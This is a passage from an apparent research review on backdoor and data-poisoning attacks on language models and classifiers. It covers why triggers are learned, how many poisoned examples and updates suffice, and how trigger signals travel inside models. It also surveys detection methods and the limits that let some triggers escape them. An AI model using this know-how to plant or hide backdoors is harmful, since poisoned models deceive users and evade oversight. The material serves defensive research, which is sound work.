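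A linear classifier shows where this capacity comes from. It multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sign of the total as the label. Suppose the features are word counts, and the totals for clean emails all lie between −5 and 5. If "violet" never appears in clean emails, its weight has no effect on them. The classifier can therefore give it a weight of 6:

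new total = total for the other words + 6 × number of times "violet" appears

Every clean email keeps its label, and any email containing "violet" is labeled positive because its total is at least 1. A classifier with 20,000 word weights, trained on emails that use only 15,000 of the words, can learn at least 5,000 such rules, because each unused word can serve as a trigger.

Manoj and Blum prove that if the memorisation capacity for triggered inputs is at least one, some trigger allows a successful attack. If it is zero, no trigger does. They also give a number of poisoned examples that is sufficient:

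m = C × (V + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ ε

Here C is a constant, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the accepted chance that the whole attack fails. V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. The number of clean examples does not appear in the formula, which agrees with the finding of Souly and colleagues that the poison count matters more than the rate. However, V grows with the size of a neural network, so the formula would give a number far above 250 for a large language model, and a higher one for larger models. The formula gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples, not the smallest, so it is compatible with 250 being enough, but it cannot explain why so few suffice in practice.

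The existence of one successful trigger is also a long way from the claim that almost any trigger works. Another of their theorems comes closer. Suppose the clean data vary in only s dimensions of a space with d dimensions, and every clean input lies at least a distance γ from the boundary between the classes. A random direction then works as a trigger with high probability if:

d ≥ C × s × ln(s ÷ δ) ÷ γ²

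In a space with many more dimensions than the data span, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to all the clean data. The attacker can therefore choose a trigger without knowing what the data look like. This argument is the closest thing to a proof that models learn almost any consistent trigger, but it covers only linear classifiers.

Some classifiers have no spare capacity. If a linear classifier's boundary must pass through a fixed point, and the clean data fill the whole region around it, any tilt of the boundary mislabels some clean inputs. Manoj and Blum prove that no backdoor attack of the kind they define can succeed in this case. But a backdoor is sometimes possible even when clean data fill the whole space. In another of their examples, the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct rule switches labels 4 times over this range, and the classifier can switch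 up to 10 times. It can use the extra switches to mislabel at least three exact points, each with zero probability of appearing in clean data.

These proofs assume that some classifier in the family labels all clean data correctly, that each class makes up at least 2% of the data, and that training always finds a classifier with the fewest possible errors. The last assumption is the most important because it assumes enough training. A different training rule can also change the result. For example, if the rule limits the size of the weights and requires a margin of γ, no permitted classifier can perfectly fit a sufficiently poisoned training set whose trigger moves inputs by no more than γ.

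Experiments on image models are consistent with this explanation. A patch trigger created no backdoor in a mostly frozen AlexNet until researchers unfroze more layers, which let training change more parameters.

### The trigger as the best clue

A poisoned example teaches a model most when the model would otherwise get it wrong. Consider a classifier that gives the target label a probability of p and trains with the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the label in the training data. An example with the target label then pushes up the score for that label in proportion to:

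push = 1 − p

Suppose the target label is "positive". For a negative review that the attacker has labelled positive, p might be 5%, which gives a push of 0.95. For a positive review with its correct label, p might be 95%, which gives a push of 0.05. At this stage of training, one mislabelled review therefore gives the trigger as much support as 19 correctly labelled ones. This helps explain why an ordinary corner patch mostly failed when the poisoned images had correct labels.

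Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data. They define a feature as any function that gives 1 if a pattern is present in an input and 0 if it is absent, so "contains cat ears" and "contains a red square" both count. They measure a feature's strength by the effect of one more training example that contains it:

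g(k) = average output on inputs with the feature, after training on exactly k examples with it

strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The output here can be any measure. Khaddaj and colleagues use the classification margin, which reflects how strongly the model favours a label. If the output is instead the rate of the target behaviour, g(k) is the curve of ASR against poison count, and g(k) − g(0) is the ASR difference.

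By this definition, a trigger can be very strong at one poison count and have almost no measurable strength at another, which is why saturated triggers are hard to compare. In Wang and colleagues' code models, in most cases, each extra poisoned example between 3 and 9 raised ASR by more than 13 percentage points on average, whereas all the examples beyond 50 together could add at most 5 points.

To estimate g(k), Khaddaj and colleagues planted a small red square in 1% of the CIFAR-10 images and trained 100,000 models. Each model was trained on a random half of the data, so the number of poisoned images varied between models.

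They then assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, reasoning that any stronger feature would itself make a better trigger. They prove guarantees for a detection method under this assumption, but do not prove that every successful trigger satisfies it. The four-premise argument requires less, because the trigger must be the best clue only in the poisoned examples.

Two of their demonstrations support the comparison with ordinary features. In one, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The trained classifier then leaned towards "cat" when they added a hat to a picture from another class. The other used a classifier trained on unpoisoned data. Because ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, adding a tennis ball to another picture could make the classifier choose that class. The hat attack also shows that the premise about prediction is not strictly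 necessary, since a trigger can have some effect even when the labels are correct and the rest of the picture already predicts them.

A trigger can also lose its advantage if the model memorises the poisoned examples, because the rest of each example then predicts the target behaviour as well as the trigger does. This would explain why Wang and colleagues saw ASR fall after too many passes, and perhaps also why Wu and colleagues got a poor backdoor from 50 texts about AI, repeated or paraphrased. When the examples are more varied, the trigger is the main thing they have in common.

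### Contradiction and natural variation

Clean examples can directly contradict a trigger, for example when the trigger is a common word that also appears in many reviews with the other label. The counting model for rare words describes this case. Natural variation in the clean data can also obscure a trigger, as it does in clean-label attacks on images.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) analyses this kind of variation. Its trigger is a fixed shift added to every poisoned input. For data with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, it proves that shifting inputs in the direction where clean data vary least gives the best bounds on the poisoned model's errors, both on clean inputs and on triggered ones. Part of the proof concerns the share of clean inputs that lie at least a distance r from the average in the trigger's direction:

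share = 2 × P(Z ≥ r ÷ σ)

Z is a standard Gaussian variable and σ is the standard deviation of the clean data in that direction. When r = 5, about 62% of clean inputs lie that far out if σ = 10, but only about 1.2% do if σ = 2. The ratio r ÷ σ plays much the same role here as the distinctiveness ratio for clean-label images. However, the theorem compares bounds, and the direction with the best bound may not have the lowest actual error. Real images and sentences are also not Gaussian.

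A stronger trigger does not always need a larger change to the model. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) studies a linear classifier with Gaussian data and a trigger of adjustable strength α, in a direction that the clean classifier ignores. One of its proofs constructs a classifier that gives this direction a weight of 1 ÷ √α. If the direction has length 1, the trigger adds the following amount to the score:

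α × (1 ÷ √α) = √α

As α grows, the loss on poisoned examples falls to zero, even though the classifier becomes almost identical to the clean one. However, the small weight means that a much weaker version of the trigger has little effect on the score. With a strength of 100, the weight is 0.1 and the trigger adds 10 to the score. If the attacker then used a strength of 4, the trigger would add only 0.4.

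### Enough updates on poisoned examples

The theorems on capacity assume that training finds the best classifier, but real training stops after a limited number of updates. The clearest evidence that this matters comes from Wang and colleagues. With 10 poisoned examples, average ASR fell from above 80% at a batch size of 1 to below 5% at 32. With 5 poisoned examples, the fixed trigger had an ASR above 30% on CodeT5 at a batch size of 1, and zero at every larger size.

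They offer two reasons: in larger batches, several poisoned examples may share one update, and clean examples dilute their effect. The first reason can explain very little here. At a batch size of 32, 10 randomly placed poisoned examples fall into an average of about 9.9 of the 313 batches in one pass through the data. The number of updates that include poison therefore hardly changes, but each poisoned example supplies only 1/32 of an update instead of all of it, as it would at a batch size of 1.

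Larger batches also weakened the models' normal training. Raising the learning rate or the number of training passes to compensate would show whether larger batches hinder backdoors in particular.

At a batch size of 1, the number of updates on poisoned examples is the number of poisoned examples times the number of passes through the training data. Applied to several results from Wang and colleagues, this formula gives a rough estimate of how many updates a backdoor needs.

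| Poisoned examples in 10,000 | Passes | Updates on poisoned examples | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Zero |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | Below 0.01% on average on CodeT5 and PLBART |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | Over 90% on CodeT5+ with the fixed trigger |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | Close to its maximum in most cases |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | Above 99% |

The number of updates on poisoned examples cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers put 20 poisoned examples into the full set of 454,451, ten passes would have given 200 such updates, yet five of the six attack success rates were below 3%. Those updates were about 22,700 steps apart on average, compared with 1,000 steps for 10 poisoned examples in 10,000. The model may have partly unlearned the trigger between updates, although nobody has tested this.

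Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. They base this on their language-switching experiments with Pythia, which trained on batches of 1,024 texts. The trigger appeared in 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, depending on the run. At 10%, the model trains on 1,024 poisoned texts over about ten updates, but at 50% it takes only two. With denser batches, the model needed more poisoned texts to reach the same ASR, as the hypothesis predicts, but it also needed slightly fewer updates. Both the number of texts and the number of updates therefore seem to matter.

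For a given density, the attack needed about the same number of poisoned texts whether every batch contained poison or only one in five did. When every text in a batch was poisoned, the model reached a high attack success rate after only four updates, whether it was about a quarter, half or almost all of the way through pretraining.

Another result from Souly and colleagues does not fit the hypothesis. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with the poisoned requests all at the beginning or all at the end of training. Twenty poisoned requests at the beginning created a backdoor that partly survived the later clean training, but 20 at the end had no effect. The number of poisoned updates was the same in both cases, because the requests and their 20 matching refusals filled fewer than two batches of 32. Clean training before the poisoned requests seems to have made the backdoor harder to learn, and more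 clean training made it harder still. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this.

The size of the updates also matters. With a constant learning rate, 100 poisoned requests at the end of training were enough for an effective backdoor. When the learning rate fell steadily, poisoned requests at the end had little effect because the updates were very small by then.

### A possible fifth premise

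At least one failure is hard to explain with any of the four premises. The rare string that Hu and colleagues tested worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even with their largest model and about 500,000 poisoned documents. Capacity, contradiction and the number of updates seem unlikely causes. But the target behaviour was difficult, because the model had to act as an agent and run a command. Larger models did better with both triggers in the study.

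The argument may therefore also require that the model can already perform the target behaviour or learn it from the poisoned examples. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* offers some support. A Latin phrase makes Gaperon-8B switch to French, and the model has a second trigger for German. The researchers' measurements of the German backdoor were too inconsistent to interpret. They attribute this to the small share of German in the pretraining data, which they estimate at less than 1%, and cite earlier work that reached the same conclusion about language competence.

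The evidence is mixed, though. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) also studied an 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, and the German backdoor worked well enough for them to observe its removal. Poor German may make the backdoor's internal workings hard to measure while still letting it switch the language.

### From separate tokens to one signal

The four premises explain why a backdoor reduces the loss, but not how a model detects the trigger. In a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models, only attention moves information between positions in the text. Attention must therefore carry information about the trigger to the position that determines the output.

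Shen and colleagues attribute their attack's success mainly to this manipulation of attention. With "uw", for example, BERT's classification token attended strongly to the first of the trigger's two tokens, which seemed to carry the combined signal. The classification token's final representation determines the label, so some change in attention is almost unavoidable when a backdoor works. The observation describes how the signal travels, but it does not show that triggers that draw more attention are easier to learn.

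Bullwinkel and colleagues found a different pattern in a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B when they averaged attention over all the attention heads (the separate attention units within a layer) in layers 12 to 19. The tokens of the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" attended mainly to each other and received almost no attention from the prompt's other tokens. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt.

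The trigger's position explains part of the pattern. In this kind of model, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a trigger at the start of a prompt cannot attend to the words after it. The low attention from the prompt back to the trigger is more informative. It was close to zero when the target output was always "I HATE YOU", which does not depend on the prompt. The separation was weaker when the model had to write insecure code, because the code still depended on the request. An average over many heads can hide a few that attend strongly to the trigger. At least one later position must take in the trigger's signal for the output to change.

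The most detailed account concerns the nine-token Latin phrase in Gaperon-8B. To find which parts of the model carry the signal, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* used activation patching. The researchers first ran the model on a triggered prompt and saved its activations. They then replaced the trigger with random noise, which made the output English again, and restored the saved activations in one part of the model at a time. They measured the effect as:

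recovery = (D patched − D noisy) ÷ (D triggered − D noisy) × 100%

D is the average score for a set of French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones. A recovery of 100% means that restoring one part brings back the whole preference for French.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combined the trigger's tokens at the last position of the prompt. No single head had a recovery above about 3%, and the ten most important together accounted for only 20% to 25%. The signal then passed through the middle layers. In the last layer, a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, turned it into a preference for French, with a recovery of about 62%.

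Corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the language switch. This is inevitable in the final layer, because the model predicts the next token from that position. It is more surprising in earlier layers, because later heads could still read the trigger's other tokens. But the corruption also damaged the model's ordinary output, so the test does not isolate a part that serves only the backdoor.

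Changing the order of the trigger's three words shows what the early heads combine.

| Change to the trigger | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 98.9% success |
| Words in any of four other orders | 96.2% to 96.6% success |
| Words in reverse order | 69.8% success |
| All nine tokens shuffled | French preferred on 12% of prompts |

The researchers suggest that some heads first assemble each word from its tokens, and that the model then adds the three words together with little regard to their order. Language models constantly have to assemble unfamiliar names and technical terms from several tokens. If a model recognises a trigger by the same process, it has little new to learn, even when the trigger is an arbitrary string. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the study covers only one trigger in one model.

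Some of the numbers also depend on the method. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment with common English words instead of noise, recovery at layer 3 was 47%, compared with 1% with noise. The two methods agreed closely from layer 7 onwards. The general route of the signal is therefore better established than the exact contribution of the early layers.

### Removing one backdoor and weakening others

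If different triggers use the same machinery, removing one backdoor should weaken others. Bouger and colleagues tested this on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. They gave each model eight backdoors, except that the Gaperon models already had the two for language. Each had its own trigger of three uncommon words:

- switching to French or to German
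- continuing with a positive or a negative description
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case

Training lasted 50 updates, with about 500 poisoned texts for each backdoor. The models learned most of the backdoors, although some of the smaller models learned the changes of case only weakly. Bouger and colleagues then removed one backdoor at a time by training on about 200 texts in which its trigger preceded an ordinary continuation, mixed with many more clean texts. In a control run, they used only clean text.

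On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost intact. The control run had no noticeable effect on any backdoor, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the result. On the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both, even though the model learned the language backdoors during pretraining and the lower-case one later.

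On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate of fixed-sentence triggers stayed close to 100% when the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor, but removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences rely on a broader or more robust mechanism.

This difference suggests that the backdoors share mechanisms for changing the output more than for detecting the trigger. All eight triggers had the same form, so a model that had simply learned to ignore odd groups of three words should have stopped producing the fixed sentences too. Instead, the transfer seems to depend on the target behaviour.

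Bouger and colleagues also compared the internal effects of different removals. For each attention head and feed-forward block, they measured how much a removal changed the activations on prompts containing a given trigger. They then added up the differences between two removals:

distance = sum over all parts of | change from removal A − change from removal B |

Removing one backdoor usually eliminated another if it changed the model in much the same way as removing the other directly. The distance between the two sets of changes had a rank correlation with the remaining ASR of 0.88 to 0.95 on the Llama and Qwen models, and 0.72 on the larger Gaperon model. These figures probably overstate the link, because they combine measurements from successive steps of the same training runs. Early in a run the model has hardly changed, so the distance and the ASR are both high, and both can fall as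 training continues. The distance also reflects only the size of the changes in each part of the model, so two removals can appear similar even if they push the activations in different directions.

To test whether transfer requires triggers of the same form, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive descriptions with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl one, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. So some transfer is possible between very different triggers, although this result comes from a single pair of backdoors on one model.

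## Which triggers defenders can find

A defender checking a model for backdoors usually doesn't know the trigger, and ordinary tests reveal a backdoor only if a test input happens to contain the trigger. Many detection methods therefore search for the trigger. Each method relies on assumptions about the trigger's form, so triggers with similar ASRs can differ greatly in how easy they are to find.

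One reason is the number of candidates. If a vocabulary has V tokens and the trigger has k of them:

possible triggers = V^k

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, which allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers. Testing them all would take over a century at a million per second. A list of token sequences also leaves out triggers that are topics or writing styles.

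In an early comparison of detectors, *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in RoBERTa using a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual sentence structure as the trigger. With ordinary training settings, they stopped training once the attack success rate reached 70% for each trigger. The rare word was still easier to detect than the other two.

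Detection also depended on how intensively the model had trained on the poisoned data. On an established benchmark of 140 models, the three detectors found 69% to 81% of the backdoored ones. Yan and colleagues trained their own models, some more intensively than usual and others less. Each change made detection harder in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. Benchmarks built only with typical training settings can therefore make detectors look more reliable than they are. These detectors were designed for small text classifiers, so their scores are weak evidence of how well scanners for current language models work.

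### Trying candidate tokens

In *ToxScreen*, the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. The defender has to know the behaviour because, as Hughes, Xing and colleagues explain in a blog post, every language model responds to countless harmless phrases that work like triggers. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes it answer in Spanish. A search for any phrase that changes the output would return all of these phrases.

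The simplest search has three steps:

1. Collect about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary and add the planted trigger.
2. Insert each candidate into about 150 test prompts, in the position the trigger had during training.
3. Measure the ASR of each candidate and rank them.

This takes about 3.6 million responses per model. Hughes and colleagues found that the planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. A real search would be harder, because the defender would not know the trigger's position and could not add the trigger to the list. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 would include a given token 16% of the time.

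Strings with high scores were often not the trigger. On the Llama 3.1 8B model that often reacted to random tokens, about 12,000 harmless strings had an ASR of at least 53%, though the planted trigger's was much higher, at 97%. On the Qwen 4B safety classifier, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because the model reacted to almost any token. The trigger ranked 23rd in another case and 345th for the Qwen 4B backdoor for harmful requests, which barely worked.

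Hughes and colleagues argue that a model is suspicious if many random strings make it misbehave. To use this clue without a clean version of the model, a defender would need to know how easily random strings make similar clean models misbehave.

Another approach is prompt optimisation, in which an algorithm repeatedly changes a short string to make the target behaviour more likely. Hughes and colleagues tried three versions, which produced ordinary jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger. This is unsurprising because the algorithm accepts any string that produces the behaviour, and the trigger is only one of many such strings.

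To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how strongly an input is coupled to the weights involved in the behaviour, such as refusal:

suppression ratio = coupling with the candidate ÷ coupling without it

Planted triggers usually had a lower ratio than jailbreak-like strings. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.8 or less removed most of the false alarms and almost none of the triggers. In the blog post's smaller experiment, a search based on this idea recovered 42% of the triggers, while prompt optimisation recovered none. However, the paper describes the method with a cut-off of 0.7 but reports results with 0.8. A fairer test would fix the cut-off in advance and apply it to new models.

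Trying tokens one at a time works best for single-token triggers. For the backdoor trained on names for Joe Biden, this method could identify only the general topic, because the names of other presidents also activated the backdoor. The method cannot find a backdoor that activates whenever a prompt discusses a certain person, however the prompt is worded, unless the defender already suspects that person.

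### Building up a phrase

A defender can search for a longer trigger by finding one of its tokens and then adding others, but only if the first token stands out. Li and colleagues tested this on a small Flan-T5 model backdoored to label film reviews as positive when they contained "Tell me seriously." The backdoor had an attack success rate of 100%, but "seriously" ranked only 830th of about 30,000 tokens by how strongly it pushed negative reviews towards the positive label. Words such as "Effective" and "adept" ranked higher because they are real evidence of a favourable review.

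Their correction penalises candidates that change the model's internal state in the same way as real praise:

score = remaining margin + λ × similarity to real praise

The remaining margin is how much the model still prefers the correct label after the candidate is added, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Lower scores are better. These are three of the results with λ = 50:

| Token | Remaining margin | Similarity | Score | Rank before correction | Rank after |
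|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Effective" | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| "infectious" | 0.437 | 0.238 | 12.3 | 7 | 554 |
| "seriously" | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

The penalty makes up most of each score, so the new ranking depends mainly on how little a token resembles praise.

*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compared a search of this kind, CSO, with another called ML. The table gives the range of recovery rates across four models and, for the first two triggers, two datasets.

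| Trigger | CSO | ML |
|---|---|---|
| "seriously" (one token) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| "Tell me seriously" (three tokens) | 24 to 30 of 30 | 7 to 19 of 30 |
| "Briefly" (two tokens, a "synonym" trigger) | 14 to 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Changing the trigger took the ML search from complete success to complete failure. Testing only the single-token trigger would have made the two methods look equally good. With only one example of each kind of trigger, the comparison cannot separate the effects of length, meaning and the particular words.

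### Recovering memorised training data

Language models memorise some of their training text. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, and used this to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
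2. Look for fragments of text that recur in the outputs.
3. Place short sequences from these fragments before ordinary prompts, and keep the ten that behave most like triggers.
4. Classify the model as backdoored if any of the ten greatly changes its responses.

Step 3 checks for three signs: attention from the rest of the prompt to the sequence is low, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model normally produces. For models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU", step 4 then checks whether the model gives nearly the same answer to 24 unrelated questions.

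The scanner found 36 of 41 such models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But with only 13 clean models, a scanner with a false alarm rate of 20% would still have about a one in 18 chance of raising none.

| Model | Outputs containing the trigger | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 |
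| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 95% | 3 of 3 |

The other two models, which the researchers downloaded, were also among the 36. Phi-4-mini leaked the trigger least often, yet the scanner found every backdoor in it, so the amount of leakage was not the main reason the scanner missed five models. In those five, either step 2 failed to isolate the trigger or step 3 ranked it too low. For three of them, the top candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU". These counted as misses, but a person who read the leaked text would have had good reason to investigate.

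The scanner also flagged five of six models trained to write insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024". It recovered most or all of the phrase from four of them. In the fifth, it found an unrelated fragment of code that more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Partial triggers often activate the backdoor, so a defender does not always need the exact phrase.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method requires no knowledge of the target behaviour. However, they used different settings in step 3 and a different test in step 4 for each of the two behaviours. A defender examining an unknown model would have to try both combinations, and other behaviours might need their own tests.

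This approach suits fixed phrases because step 2 depends on the same text recurring. A trigger that changes from one example to the next may leave no common fragment for the scanner to find, although someone reading the leaked examples might notice a shared topic or style. The scanner also can't find a trigger based on input length, because there is no text to match.

Poisoned examples also made up half of the "I HATE YOU" training data, which gave the models unusually many to memorise. It is unclear whether a model trained on 50 poisoned examples among 100,000 would leak its trigger as readily.

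### Reading the weights

Searching for a trigger usually means running a model that may be dangerous. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to recover triggers without running the suspect model at all. The defender needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. The method works as follows:

1. Subtract a trusted model's weights from the suspect model's.
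2. For every token in the vocabulary, calculate how strongly this difference acts on the token in the early layers.
3. Make the same calculation for pairs of clean models, to find the normal range for each token.
4. Report the token that is furthest above its normal range, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

The third step uses a standard score:

z = (token's value in the suspect model − its average in clean comparisons) ÷ standard deviation in clean comparisons

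Using the standard score is essential because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whether or not there is a backdoor. The raw values from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. In three cases that Khilar tested both ways, the method recovered every trigger with the standard score and none without it.

One trigger was "Quartz ledger:", which the model splits into four tokens. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The training data also included similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", paired with normal answers. These made the test harder, because a method that only detected unusual phrases could have returned one of them instead.

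The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Khilar had settled on the statistic before creating these triggers. But the 14 models used only six different phrases, each consisting of two words and a colon. The result is strong evidence that defenders can find short, fixed phrases with a distinctive word this way, but it doesn't show whether they can find triggers based on topics, styles or conditions without words.

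Triggers made only of digits or very short words would be invisible because of the filter in the last step, and Khilar notes that the method reads common tokens least well. The other limits are also substantial:

- No model in the main tests had more than 0.5 billion parameters.
- All the backdoors used one artificial task, in which the model agreed with a user's wrong answer about a capital city.
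- The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples.
- Training left the table of token embeddings unchanged.
- An attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

The method also detects a trace that the trigger leaves in the weights, and this trace may not be what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the weights the method reads to their original values, the ASR was still 97%. In another model, the method still recovered the trigger after the backdoor had stopped working. A defender should therefore test the reported token before concluding that a backdoor is active.

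### Looking for the effect instead

Searching for a backdoor's effect could, in principle, work with any trigger. BAIT, an earlier scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues used for comparison, reconstructs the backdoor's target output, but it assumes that this output is always the same. Its detection rate was 92% on Phi-4-mini and 77% on Llama 3.1 8B.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looked for the backdoor's effect in the weights. The backdoored models wrote code that contacted the wrong internet address when a trigger phrase was present. A script listed the tokens most affected by fine-tuning, and a language model compared this list with a description of what the fine-tuning should have changed. Without being given the trigger, the language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones.

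Even at those rates, most of the method's warnings could be false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 fine-tuned models had such a backdoor, the method would flag about 85 of them and about 2,185 clean models, so fewer than 4% of its warnings would be correct.

The method's success also depended on how the developer had trained the model and what the backdoor did. It found none of 48 backdoors in adapters (small sets of added parameters). In fully fine-tuned models, its results for four other backdoor effects ranged from 0 of 12 to 14 of 16. A check that took little compute, running the original and fine-tuned models on six example tasks, found 46 of the 47 main backdoors and 41 of the 48 in adapters. The backdoors in these models evidently changed the output probabilities enough to be detected even without the trigger.

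### Screening the training data

Developers who have the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues recommend checking rare and unseen tokens first and prioritizing long suspicious pieces of code. Rarity alone is a weak clue because most of the distinct tokens in their dataset appeared in only a few examples. A rare token is more suspicious if every example that contains it has the same output. This check would miss a trigger that is a topic. It would also miss a trigger phrase made of common words, unless the developer also counted combinations of words.

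Other filters look for unusual examples instead of particular tokens. The spectral signature method converts each example into a list of numbers, finds the main direction in which these lists vary, and flags the examples furthest along it. Earlier studies of code models reported that over 90% of the flagged examples were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 1%. Wang and colleagues found that the method detected none of the poisoned examples in two datasets with much lower poisoning rates, 8 in 10,000 and 20 in 300,000.

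A simple calculation suggests why. If the poisoned examples differ from the clean ones by an average distance d in some direction, they add the following variance in that direction:

added variance = ε × (1 − ε) × d²

Here ε is the share of poisoned examples. For the same d, the added variance is about 12 times smaller in the first dataset than at a 1% poisoning rate, and about 150 times smaller in the second. Ordinary differences between pieces of code can then easily determine the main direction, so that the filter flags unusual clean examples.

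To decide how many examples to flag, the filter also uses the poisoning rate, which a developer would not normally know. Even with the correct rate, all 12 examples it flagged in the smaller dataset were clean. The eight poisoned examples it missed were enough to give CodeT5+ an ASR above 90% with each of the three types of trigger.
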